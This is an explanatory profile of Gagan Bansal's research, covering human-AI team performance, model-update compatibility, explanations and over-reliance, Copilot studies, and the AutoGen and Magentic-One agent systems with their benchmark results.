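# Gagan Bansal on human-AI teams and the risks of AI agents

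## From doctoral student to Microsoft: why the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate (2015 to 2021)

Gagan Bansal is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research who studies when a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. He earned his first degree at IIT Delhi (2011 to 2015) and his doctorate at the University of Washington (2015 to 2021), where Daniel Weld advised him. His CV lists internships at Microsoft Research in the summers of 2018 and 2019 under Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz. He joined the staff in January 2022 and became a principal researcher in November 2025. According to Microsoft Research, he was a technical lead of AutoGen, a toolkit for building teams of AI agents, from 2023 until it moved from research to product in mid-2025, and he also co-led Magentic-One, one such team. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing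 the web or running code, to reach a goal someone gave it. Nearly all of this work has several authors, and the views in a joint paper belong to all of them.

Bansal's doctoral work dealt with a simpler arrangement. An AI system recommends an answer, such as that a patient is likely to be back in hospital within a month, and a doctor decides what to do about it. The two form a human-AI team, a person and an AI system working on the same task. If the team gets more right than either the doctor or the AI would alone, it has reached complementary performance. To achieve this, the doctor must know when to accept the AI's recommendation. The AI may help by attaching a confidence, its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The doctor also builds a mental model, an idea of when the AI will be right and when it will fail. If the doctor overestimates the AI, the result is over-reliance,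 which means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong.

Most developers make such a system as accurate as possible and then give it to users. In his doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) compares this to choosing a tennis doubles partner from the singles rankings. Doubles requires skills that those rankings don't measure, so the best singles player may not be the right choice.

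### Mistakes a classifier is sure of

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Researchers call the mistakes it makes with high confidence unknown unknowns. These are troublesome because the classifier's confidence gives the user no warning, as low confidence would. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, looked for a way to find such mistakes in a classifier that somebody else had trained, such as a commercial image-recognition service. The user has many inputs that the classifier has labelled confidently but can have a human check only a few, so the problem is choosing which ones to check.

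Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues had proposed a search method in 2017 that gave one point for every such mistake it found. The tenth near-identical mistake counted as much as the first of a new kind, so a search that maximized its score would keep finding similar mistakes. Bansal and Weld trained a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, leaving out all the black cats. With the older scoring, the search returned a run of very similar pictures, most of them striped tabbies near a cage.

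Their replacement scores a set of discovered mistakes by how much of the full set of inputs it accounts for. For each input, it multiplies the similarity to the nearest mistake found so far by the classifier's confidence on that input, then adds up the results. A near-duplicate of a known mistake therefore adds almost nothing, while a mistake in a new and crowded region adds a lot. Because returns diminish, a search that chose the biggest gain at each step would come within a constant factor of the best possible score if the locations of the mistakes were known. In practice they aren't, so Bansal and Weld's search started with estimates based on the classifier's confidence and revised them cluster by cluster as the human checker reported back.

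On four data sets, the method reached on average 60.9% of the score of the all-knowing version and beat the older method by 24% to 46%. The second comparison is a little unfair because the older method was designed for a different goal. A larger limitation is that "accounting for" an input meant only that it resembled a known mistake in its pixels or words. Nobody tested whether a person who had seen the discovered mistakes could predict the next one.

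In the other 2018 paper, a survey titled *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal discuss what a person would need to make such predictions. They define a model as intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to an input will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. Their main example is a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. It was accurate on the test data because asthma patients in the records had usually received fast and aggressive treatment, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthmatic whom nobody had treated yet. The doctors could catch this because the model added up a separate curve for each factor, so they could look at the curve for asthma and also set it to zero.

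Deep neural networks have no such curves, so any explanation of one has to simplify it and leave out part of the truth. Weld and Bansal thought this conflict between simplicity and faithfulness was almost unavoidable. They proposed making explanation a conversation, in which the user can ask why the system did not give some other answer, ask for more detail, or edit the input to see what happens. In 2018 they illustrated the idea with a mocked-up dialogue but had not tested such a system on users.

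### Learning when Marvin is wrong

The experiments with people began during the Microsoft internships. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked what kinds of AI mistakes people can learn to anticipate. They called the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. The user's mental model is then an approximation of that line, based on experience.

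The researchers built a game in which workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk watched objects come down an assembly line and decided whether each was defective. An AI called Marvin made a recommendation, and the worker could accept it or press a "compute" button that supplied the right answer. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so workers had no use for learning to spot defects and could benefit only from learning when Marvin failed.

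Marvin's failures also followed a rule, which the researchers varied. In the simple version, it failed on one combination of features, such as red squares. In the more complex version, it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. The researchers also varied the number of features a worker could see, from two to seven, and how regular the failures were. In some conditions, Marvin failed only when the rule applied, either every time, 85% of the time or 70% of the time. In the messiest condition, it failed on 85% of the cases under the rule and 15% of all the others.

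Workers did learn when Marvin failed. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first noticed the failures on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only after more losses worked out that the problem was small circles of either colour. She made most of her mistakes in the first half of a hundred rounds. Across workers, scores were lower when two combinations of features made Marvin fail than when only one did, and they generally fell as the number of visible features rose. The share of workers choosing correctly climbed towards 100% when Marvin failed only where the rule applied, even if not every time, but stayed near 50% when it also failed elsewhere.

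That last contrast is the most striking number in the study, but I would not put all of it down to confusion.

 

In cases outside the rule, accepting Marvin's recommendation earned an average of 1 cent a round in the messy condition (85% of 4 cents minus 15% of 16 cents), compared with 4 cents in the clean condition. So a worker in the messy condition who gave up on Marvin and always pressed "compute" lost very little.

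The researchers hired 25 workers per condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as probable spam, which left about 19 and may have removed honest workers who never learned the rule. Adding conditions to a single failure combination (for example, small red striped circles instead of small circles) raised scores because it made the failures more specific, which conflicts with a plain reading of "simpler is better". Bansal and colleagues still recommended that developers prefer simple, regular error boundaries, and accept a slightly less accurate model to get them when the team gains more than the AI loses.

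Later work has explored the idea without settling it. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people who won more often alongside an AI player also judged its abilities more accurately, though this may be because skilled players do both. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how the AI performs on particular groups of cases, so that users don't have to learn this from mistakes that lose them money. In July 2026, the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* still described research comparing different patterns of AI error as scarce.

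### When a better model makes a worse partner

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues pointed out that when a developer replaces an AI with a more accurate one, the new model may fail in places where users have learned to trust the old one. They measured this with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

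If an old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90, but all 10 of the new model's errors fall among the 80 that the old one got right, compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. A user who had learned exactly when the old model was right now wrongly trusts the new one in 10 cases, and gains nothing yet from the 20 cases where the AI has improved, because the user still overrides it there. At the payoffs of the assembly-line game, this user earned $3.20 per hundred cases before the update (80 times 4 cents). Although the new model is more accurate, the same habits now earn $1.20, less than half as much, because 70 correct acceptances bring in $2.80 and 10 wrong ones cost $1.60.

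In the researchers' own game, too, incompatible updates hurt team performance even though they improved the AI, while compatible ones helped. The researchers then found that ordinary machine learning did not produce compatible updates by itself on three high-stakes classification tasks. Compatibility could be surprisingly low even when the new model was trained on all the old data plus more.

The researchers' remedy was to change how the new model is trained. A learning algorithm normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training examples. The researchers added a penalty equal to the loss on the examples the old model had classified correctly, multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. A weight of zero gives ordinary training, and a larger weight penalizes new errors more heavily. Bansal reports in the thesis that the first gains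 in compatibility generally reduced accuracy only a little, while later gains reduced it more. Two alternative penalties, which pushed the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, did worse because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities less reliable.

How much accuracy is worth giving up for compatibility depends on how long people take to relearn after an update. Workers in the Marvin game needed dozens of rounds, with feedback after each. They would soon recover from the $1.20 loss and then benefit from the better model permanently. A judge or doctor may not learn for months, or ever, that a recommendation was wrong, so the case for compatible updates is much stronger for them.

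### Training for the team

Compatible updates protect the user's existing mental model. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020; presented at the AAAI conference in 2021) went further by including the user's behaviour in the training objective from the start.

The user in this paper has two options, to accept the AI's recommendation or to ignore it and solve the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving costs an extra λ in time and effort, and a person who solves a case gets it right with probability *a*. If the AI's confidence is *p*, accepting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)β on average, and solving is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. Setting the two equal gives the confidence above which a rational user accepts:

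*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who is always right (*a* = 1), with a penalty of 1 for a mistake and 0.5 for solving the task, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%. Below that threshold the user will ignore the AI's answer, so its accuracy there doesn't help the team.

A made-up example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Model A is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 73% on the rest, or 84% overall. Model B is right 100% of the time on the first half and 60% on the rest, or 80% overall. Both models' confidence scores are accurate. With either model, the user accepts its answers on the first half and solves the second half alone, which yields a utility of 0.5 per case. On the first half, A yields 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 per case and B yields 1. The team therefore averages 0.70 with A and 0.75 with B, even though B is less accurate overall.

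The ranking reverses again if the user accepts every recommendation, since A then yields 0.68 and B only 0.60. B also yields only 0.60 if it is overconfident and reports 90% confidence on the half of cases where it is right 60% of the time, because even a perfectly rational user will then accept. The argument therefore requires that the user weigh costs correctly and that the AI's reported confidence match its accuracy. Bansal and colleagues state both assumptions, along with a third, that the person is equally accurate on every case. The third is a large simplification because it removes the most obvious reason for having a team, which is that people and machines are good at different cases.

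To test the idea, the researchers trained two kinds of model, a linear one and a small neural network, on two synthetic data sets and four real ones. They trained each model once in the standard way and once to maximise the team's expected utility, and averaged over 50 random splits of the data. On a synthetic set built to match the argument, expected utility for the linear model rose from 0.524 to a little over 0.6. On the real data the gains were smaller. These are the results for the linear models at the costs used above, with standard training before each arrow and team training after it:

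| Data set | Accuracy | Expected utility | Utility from actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Recidivism | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths (MIMIC) | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

The two utility columns give different results. Expected utility rises with the probability a model places on the true answer, so a correct recommendation made at 99% scores higher than the same recommendation made at 80%. The last column counts only the rewards for what the team decided. By that measure, team training lowered utility on all four real data sets, and it did the same for the neural networks.

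The FICO and recidivism results are odder still, because both retrained models end up at 0.5, exactly what a person earns by solving every case alone. Bansal and colleagues explain that the retrained FICO model had learned to be uncertain about every case, which amounts to giving no advice. They take this as a sign that some tasks may be better without an AI adviser, and in terms of expected utility that follows. But going by actual outcomes, the ordinary FICO model had been worth having, at 0.575, and the retraining lost that gain.

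The researchers first suspected that the mismatch arose because the training procedure was getting stuck, so they cut the data sets down to two features and searched the possible linear models exhaustively. The mismatch remained. They concluded that it came from the gap between the quantity they were optimising and the outcomes they were counting, and left it as an open problem. Gains in expected utility were larger when the person was less reliable. With a person who is right 80% of the time, the gain on FICO was 0.133 instead of 0.013. The gains mostly shrank as the penalty for mistakes rose, because a cautious user accepts less advice, and on the hospital data they disappeared once the penalty for a mistake was five times the reward for a correct decision.

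The experiments used the formula in place of human users, and the paper's ethical statement warns that its policy of trusting a confident AI without further thought "can be dangerous" in real settings. The paper shows that the most accurate model *can* be the worse teammate. It does not show that this is common, or that anyone yet knows how to train the better teammate on real data.

The thesis combines the three Microsoft projects with a 2021 study of AI explanations under the maxims of its title: help users understand when to trust the AI, preserve the mental model they have built, and train the AI for the team's performance. The formula assumes a rational user, but participants in the explanation study became more likely to accept the AI's advice when it came with an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong. Such users are closer to the user who accepts everything, for whom model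 A is the better partner.

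## Do explanations and code suggestions help people? (2021 to 2025)

By 2021 many researchers thought that an AI adviser should explain its recommendations, and they had experiments to back this up. People who saw explanations spotted more fake hotel reviews, for example, than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, went back over eight such studies and found the same catch in all of them. The team with explanations beat the person, but the AI alone would have done better still. Four of the eight:

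| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing income bracket (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition prediction (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

Removing the person would have made decisions in these tasks more accurate. The gap between the AI's accuracy and the person's also makes the benefit of explanations hard to interpret. When the AI is right 87% of the time and the person does little better than a coin toss, anything that gets the person to accept more advice will raise accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

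### Matching the AI to the person

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 100 for each condition. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, another did the same for 50 book reviews, and a third answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in law-school admission tests. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on law questions. Workers judging reviews earned 5 cents for each correct decision, plus a bonus if their accuracy passed 90%, which they could not reach just by copying the AI.

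On each task, one group worked alone and another saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The other groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first explained only the recommended answer, by highlighting the words in the review that had counted most towards it. The second also highlighted, in another colour, the words that favoured the opposite answer. The third, which the researchers called adaptive, explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was not. They hoped this would make people think harder about the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

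The researchers knew of no program that could write a sensible explanation for a law question, so they wrote short arguments themselves, starting from a test-preparation book. They also hand-picked phrases for some of the reviews, to see whether better explanations would change the result.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. With the AI's recommendation and confidence, people reached 89%, and with an explanation of the recommended answer added, 88%. On the other two tasks too, every team beat both the person and the AI, and no kind of explanation improved significantly on confidence alone. The hand-picked phrases didn't help accuracy either, though people rated them as more useful.

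Although the result was null, the study was probably large enough to detect an effect. The spread of scores on beer reviews implies a 95% interval from roughly a 2.5-point loss to a half-point gain, so explaining the recommended answer helped very little at most on that task.

Every assisted group in the study saw the confidence score, so the data can't separate the score's contribution to the seven-point gain from the contribution of having a second opinion.

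### Help when the AI is right, harm when it is wrong

The flat averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its recommendations in both cases. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in people's accuracy when it is right almost exactly cancels a five-point loss when it is wrong, so average accuracy can stay flat while over-reliance grows.

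On book reviews, by contrast, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by 5% over showing confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because the AI's mistakes were mostly on reviews that nearly everyone could judge correctly unaided. People got feedback after every round, so they saw the AI fail on easy cases and may have learned to discount it, however convincing the highlighted words looked. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review workers said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law questions. Assistance of any kind also helped least on book reviews, adding about 2% over working alone compared with 20% on the law questions, because there were few book reviews that people found hard and the AI got right.

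This account is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and they mention that other differences between the tasks could explain the results.

As intended, the adaptive explanations led people to agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but accuracy did not improve. The researchers suggest two reasons. Someone who rightly doubts the AI still has to solve the problem, and an explanation of two answers may not make that easier. The adaptive design also gives no warning when the AI is confident but wrong, and these mistakes are the unknown unknowns of Bansal's first paper.

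Few people seem to have used explanations to check the AI. About 5% of the coded comments from workers who had seen explanations mentioned using them to test the AI's reasoning, while 9% mentioned using the highlights to read faster. Reading faster could be useful in a real job, but the study measured team performance only by accuracy.

The study had other limits. The participants were crowd workers on tasks that need little training, so the result may not carry over to doctors or judges. The study tested only two explanation formats, highlighted words and short written arguments. Participants also always saw the AI's advice before answering, which may have anchored them on it. Asking for their own answers first might produce more independent judgments, but it would take longer.

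The paper doesn't show that explanations improve decisions only when people have "enough expertise to disagree with the model," although Bansal's website now summarises it that way. It lists expertise among the factors the researchers did not explore. The closest support is the book-review result, where people could easily see that the AI was wrong. The claim may still be at least partly right. In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, Farmer and Ho (2025) had people guess locations in a geography game and found that experience affected which kind of explanation helped. Openness, a personality trait, also had an effect, which suggests that expertise is not the only user characteristic that matters.

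### Explanations that people can check

There is also evidence against the website's version from Bansal's own research. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (presented at the ACL conference in 2021), González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested a system that answers factual questions from Wikipedia. More than 500 crowd workers each heard or read 40 of its answers, exactly half of which were correct, and had to accept or reject each one.

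Workers who heard only the answer judged 57.2% of cases correctly. Adding the system's confidence, a comparison missing from the CHI study, raised this to 68.1%, and adding a spoken sentence of evidence from Wikipedia raised it to 75.6%. A whole paragraph of evidence worked best on a screen, where workers judged 77.6% of cases correctly. When the paragraph was read aloud, they judged only 70.4% correctly, which was not significantly better than when they were given the system's confidence. The spoken sentence also reduced over-reliance, with workers accepting 34% of wrong answers instead of 40%.

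Most of these people presumably did not know the answers, so their ability to disagree with the system did not come from expertise. González and colleagues suggest that the explanations worked because they gave people new information. A passage from Wikipedia can confirm or contradict an answer, whereas highlighting words in a beer review only points to text the reader already has. The test did favour explanations in one respect, because the researchers had removed questions where the system was right but its evidence failed to support the answer, and real users would encounter those cases. A passage that only sounded relevant could also mislead people. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and offered a sentence about his birth and his religious order. Such plausible but irrelevant evidence accounted for at least 60% of the errors people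 made with explanations.

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the CHI study, turned this into a general theory in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, regardless of how clearly it describes the AI's reasoning. A marked path through a maze would help, for example, because anyone can trace it. For most decisions, no explanation makes such a check possible, so they conclude that explanations will rarely produce complementary performance.

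Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) put more weight on effort in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they might lose by accepting it, and skip the check when it is too much work. They report that explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions, even when nothing forced people to think. The CHI result therefore applies to explanations that were hard or impossible to check, as most were at the time.

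Bansal next studied how people think while they decide. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they guessed either whether someone earned over $50,000 or what profession a short biography described. People overrode the AI when they had a strong hunch (one participant knew that truck drivers can be well paid), when the explanation relied on a feature they thought irrelevant, or when they saw signs that the AI could not handle the case. Bansal also helped organise workshops on trust and reliance at CHI in 2022 and 2023.

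Each person saw two kinds of explanation. One showed how much each feature or word contributed to the AI's prediction. With it, people scored 60.6% on incomes and 64.4% on biographies, about the same as they scored alone, and they did worse than alone on the cases the AI got wrong. The other showed two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. With these examples, people scored 71% on both tasks, while the AI was right on 62.5% of the cases they saw. The examples were an especially strong warning when the AI had been wrong about both.

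The researchers call these numbers exploratory, and the income result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Two features of the design also limit the comparison with the CHI study. The examples included true answers, so they gave people new information about the task as well as about the AI. No group saw the AI's prediction with only a confidence score. Two wrong predictions on similar cases are a kind of low-confidence signal, so a score alone might have had some of the same effect.

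### What the AI knows that the person doesn't

The teams in the CHI study all beat both partners, which is unusual. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that teams in earlier experiments frequently did worse than the better partner alone. Teams were more likely to beat the better partner when the person was better than the AI, or when the AI handled only part of a task. Bansal and colleagues had made success easier by matching the two partners' accuracy, though their results on book reviews suggest that equal accuracy is not enough if both partners fail on the same cases.

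Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, tested that point directly. They trained two image classifiers, one in the ordinary way and one that also learned from people's answers so that it would do well on pictures people found hard. They then chose 15 distorted pictures on which each classifier was wrong 26.7% of the time. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. With the ordinary classifier they were wrong 24.7% of the time, and with the one that had learned from people's answers, 14.6%.

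This is the best experimental support so far for the idea in Bansal's thesis that the AI should suit its partner, and it relies on differences between person and machine that his formula for team utility left out. It does not settle whether a less accurate AI is worth having, because the researchers picked pictures on which the two classifiers tied. Across the full test set, the complementary classifier had an error rate of 33.75%, against 26.66% for the other.

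In a second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues asked participants to estimate house prices and gave some of them a photograph of each house. The AI had only figures such as floor area, and its average error was $163,080. Human-AI teams with photographs did significantly better, with an average error of $148,009. Teams without photographs averaged $160,095, which was not significantly better than the AI alone.

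*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of an AI as how much it can improve the decisions of someone who already has their own information. By this measure, an AI can be valuable to a novice but nearly worthless to an expert who already has the same information. It can also become more accurate without becoming more useful, if it improves only on cases the person already got right.

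The same test applies to explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from an explanation beyond what people's own decisions already reflect. In its example, the gain was very small. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (ICLR 2026) adapts SHAP, a common method for scoring how much each feature contributed to a prediction, to highlight information the person is missing. In a user study, the adapted version reduced errors more than ordinary SHAP did. So feature-based explanations can help, provided someone first works out what the user doesn't know.

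### Checking an assistant's code

From 2022, Bansal and his Microsoft colleagues studied programming with GitHub Copilot, a task in which the programmer's job is to check the AI's suggestions. At the time, Copilot showed a suggestion in grey whenever the programmer paused, and the programmer could accept it with a keystroke or keep typing. Coding agents have since taken over much larger pieces of work, so the figures below describe an earlier kind of tool.

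For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022, presented at CHI in 2024), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues recorded 21 programmers doing short tasks, then had them watch the recordings and label each moment with one of 12 activities. The programmers spent the largest share of their time checking code suggestions, 22.4% on average, compared with 14% writing new code. They often accepted a suggestion first and examined it afterwards, so acceptance rates overstated how much of the code they were happy with. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

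On his website, Bansal calls this the largest observational study of Copilot use and says its main finding is that programmers spend more time verifying than writing. That was true on average, but people varied widely, and checking was the top activity for only 6 of the 21 participants. Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so the study doesn't show whether checking took more time than the suggestions saved, though 17 participants thought they had finished faster with Copilot.

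If checking is expensive, an assistant could save time by staying quiet. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?* (AAAI 2024), worked out when it should. Showing a suggestion costs the time to check it plus any wait. If the programmer accepts, it saves the time to write the code minus the time to edit the suggestion. The suggestion is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is at least

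(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Suppose checking takes 5 seconds, waiting 1, writing 30 and editing 10. The threshold is then (5 + 1)/(30 − 10), or 30%. But the researchers could not predict these times well, so they predicted only whether programmers would accept a suggestion, and hid the suggestions least likely to be accepted. On records of 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers, the method could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and 95% of those hidden would have been rejected. GitHub put a minimal version of the method into Copilot.

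The test used old records, so it did not measure time saved. The researchers also warn against using acceptance to choose *which* suggestion to show, because that can favour fragments over complete pieces of code.

Correctness, like acceptance, is a poor guide to the value of a code suggestion. For *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022, published at ACL 2023), Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, including Bansal, asked 49 programmers to rate AI-written code. The programmers rated 42% of the pieces that failed their automatic tests as at least "somewhat useful", typically because the code was easy to fix. The exact share means little, since the researchers deliberately picked many problems where a failing answer looked close to a correct one. The raters could also see a correct solution, which makes it easier to tell how little needs fixing.

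The last of these studies tested whether highlighting parts of AI-written code helps programmers correct it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers flawed code in three forms: with no highlights, with highlights on the tokens (words or symbols) to which the model had given the lowest probability, or with highlights on the tokens a programmer would most likely need to change. Highlighting the tokens likely to need changes helped people finish faster and make more targeted edits. Highlighting improbable tokens was no better than highlighting nothing. Improbable tokens are not always errors. When a variable could have many good names, for example, the model gives each one a low probability.

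The researchers found the tokens that needed changing by having nine other programmers correct the same code beforehand. The experiment shows that a good warning saves time, but a working tool would have to produce that warning for code nobody has corrected yet.

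## AutoGen and Magentic-One: how the agents worked and what went wrong (2023 to 2024)

In the Copilot studies, the AI's code did nothing until a programmer accepted and ran it. While those studies were still coming out, Bansal was helping to build systems in which one AI agent writes code and another runs it. Developers who use such systems decide whether to include a human check.

### AutoGen

*AutoGen* (2023), by Wu, Bansal and colleagues, describes free-to-use software for building agents that solve a task by sending each other messages. An agent can rely on a large language model (the kind of AI that powers ChatGPT), a tool such as a program that runs code, a person, or a mixture of these. When an agent receives a message, it automatically replies, and the exchange continues until it reaches a stopping condition.

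The simplest application has two agents. An assistant uses a language model to write code for the task. A "user proxy" then asks the person for input and, if the person gives none, runs the code and returns the output. If the output is an error message, the assistant corrects the code and tries again. In Bansal's doctoral experiments the person decided every case, whereas here the code runs if the person stays silent.

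Developers can also choose how often an agent asks for a person's input. On the setting "always", it asks after every step. On "terminate", it carries on by itself and consults the person only about ending the conversation, and on "never" it doesn't wait for input. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, which Bansal co-wrote, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the code of ten applications built on AutoGen and rated seven of them as never consulting the user. They warn that a person's presence can mislead, because one agent may talk to the user while many others work out of sight.

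One of the ten was AutoGen Studio, which a group including Bansal introduced in June 2024. It lets people assemble and debug a team of agents with little or no programming. Users can let the agents run any code, inside or outside a container, a sealed-off software environment that protects the rest of the computer.

In an example from the AutoGen paper, a larger team answers questions about a coffee supply chain, such as what would happen if supplier 1 could no longer ship to roastery 2. An agent called the Commander passes the question to a Writer, which writes code to calculate the answer. The Commander then sends the code to a Safeguard, which checks whether it is safe to run. If the Safeguard raises an alarm, the code goes back to the Writer with an explanation. Otherwise the Commander runs it and asks the Writer to put the result into words, for example that total costs would rise by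 10.5%.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a separate Safeguard helped by comparing this team with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code. They gave each version 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, and measured how well it identified unsafe code. Their measure was the F1 score, which falls when a version misses unsafe code or raises false alarms. The team's score was 8% higher with GPT-4 and 35% higher with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Wu and colleagues conclude that using several agents is "necessary" for this application. That conclusion is too strong, because the separate Safeguard helped much less with the better model and might help even less with later ones.

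Their chess application is better evidence for separate checks. A board agent compared each proposed move with the rules and sent illegal moves back to the player. When the researchers removed this agent and only instructed the players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the games.

The Safeguard and the board agent are both software, and Wu and colleagues give little guidance on when a person should step in. They leave the best balance between automation and human control to future work. They also warn that letting agents change things outside the conversation, for instance by installing software, could be risky, and they ask developers to add suitable safeguards.

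Bansal is the second of the AutoGen paper's 14 authors. According to his CV, the paper won a best-paper award at a workshop on language-model agents at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, but on his website he lists the award as from COLM, the conference that published the paper later that year. Bansal describes AutoGen as the core of Microsoft Agent Framework, the company's later toolkit for building agents.

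### How Magentic-One works

With AutoGen, developers choose the agents that make up a team. In *Magentic-One*, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used it to build one ready-made team for a wide range of tasks involving the web and files. Bansal was one of four research leads, with Adam Fourney, Hussein Mozannar and Cheng Tan.

A lead agent called the Orchestrator plans the work and directs four specialists. WebSurfer operates a web browser. It turns each request from the Orchestrator into a single action, such as clicking a link, and reports back with a screenshot and a description of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the expert knows what to do but has to rely on the caller to do it. FileSurfer can read documents but not change them. Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which has no language model of its own, runs them.

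The Orchestrator works in two loops. The outer loop starts when a request comes in. The Orchestrator first fills in a "task ledger" with facts it has, facts it needs to look up, facts it can work out, and educated guesses. Keeping guesses apart from facts lets the team use what the language model recalls without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then writes a plan that matches steps to the specialists. The plan serves as a hint, and the agents may depart from it.

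The inner loop carries out the plan. On each pass, the Orchestrator answers five questions:

1. Is the task complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent get?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. When the counter passes a limit, which was two in the experiments, the Orchestrator returns to the outer loop, considers what went wrong, updates the facts and guesses, and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their memory of the conversation and start on the new plan. The process ends when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or the team reaches a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then reports an answer or its best guess.

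Fourney and colleagues illustrate the design with a request for a survey and a short slide presentation of the past month's papers on AI safety. The Orchestrator would plan to search for abstracts, download the relevant papers, summarise them and make the slides. WebSurfer would find and download the papers, and FileSurfer would open them and extract the main points. Coder would write a program to produce the slides, and ComputerTerminal would run it and return any errors for Coder to fix. If a website refused the downloads, a few failed attempts would push the counter past its limit, and the Orchestrator might then record that it couldn't download from that site and plan to look for the papers elsewhere.

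### What it could do in 2024

The researchers tested Magentic-One on three benchmarks. GAIA contains questions that require several steps and tools, and a program checks the answers. For one question, an assistant has to find the US cities where presidents were born, look up their coordinates and work out which two are farthest apart from west to east. AssistantBench questions require everyday information from real websites, such as which supermarkets near Lincoln Park in Chicago sell a ready-to-eat salad for under $15. WebArena has 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop and a discussion forum.

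| Benchmark | Magentic-One | Best other system, October 2024 | GPT-4 alone | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 38.0% | 40.5% | 6.7% | 92.0% |
| AssistantBench, partial credit | 27.7% | 26.4% | 16.5% | not given |
| AssistantBench, exact answers | 13.3% | 13.8% | 6.1% | not given |
| WebArena | 32.8% | 57.1% | 14.9% | 78.2% |

On GAIA and AssistantBench, the differences between Magentic-One and the best rival were small enough to be due to chance. These results are now out of date, and by July 2025 the best entry on GAIA's public leaderboard had reached 80%.

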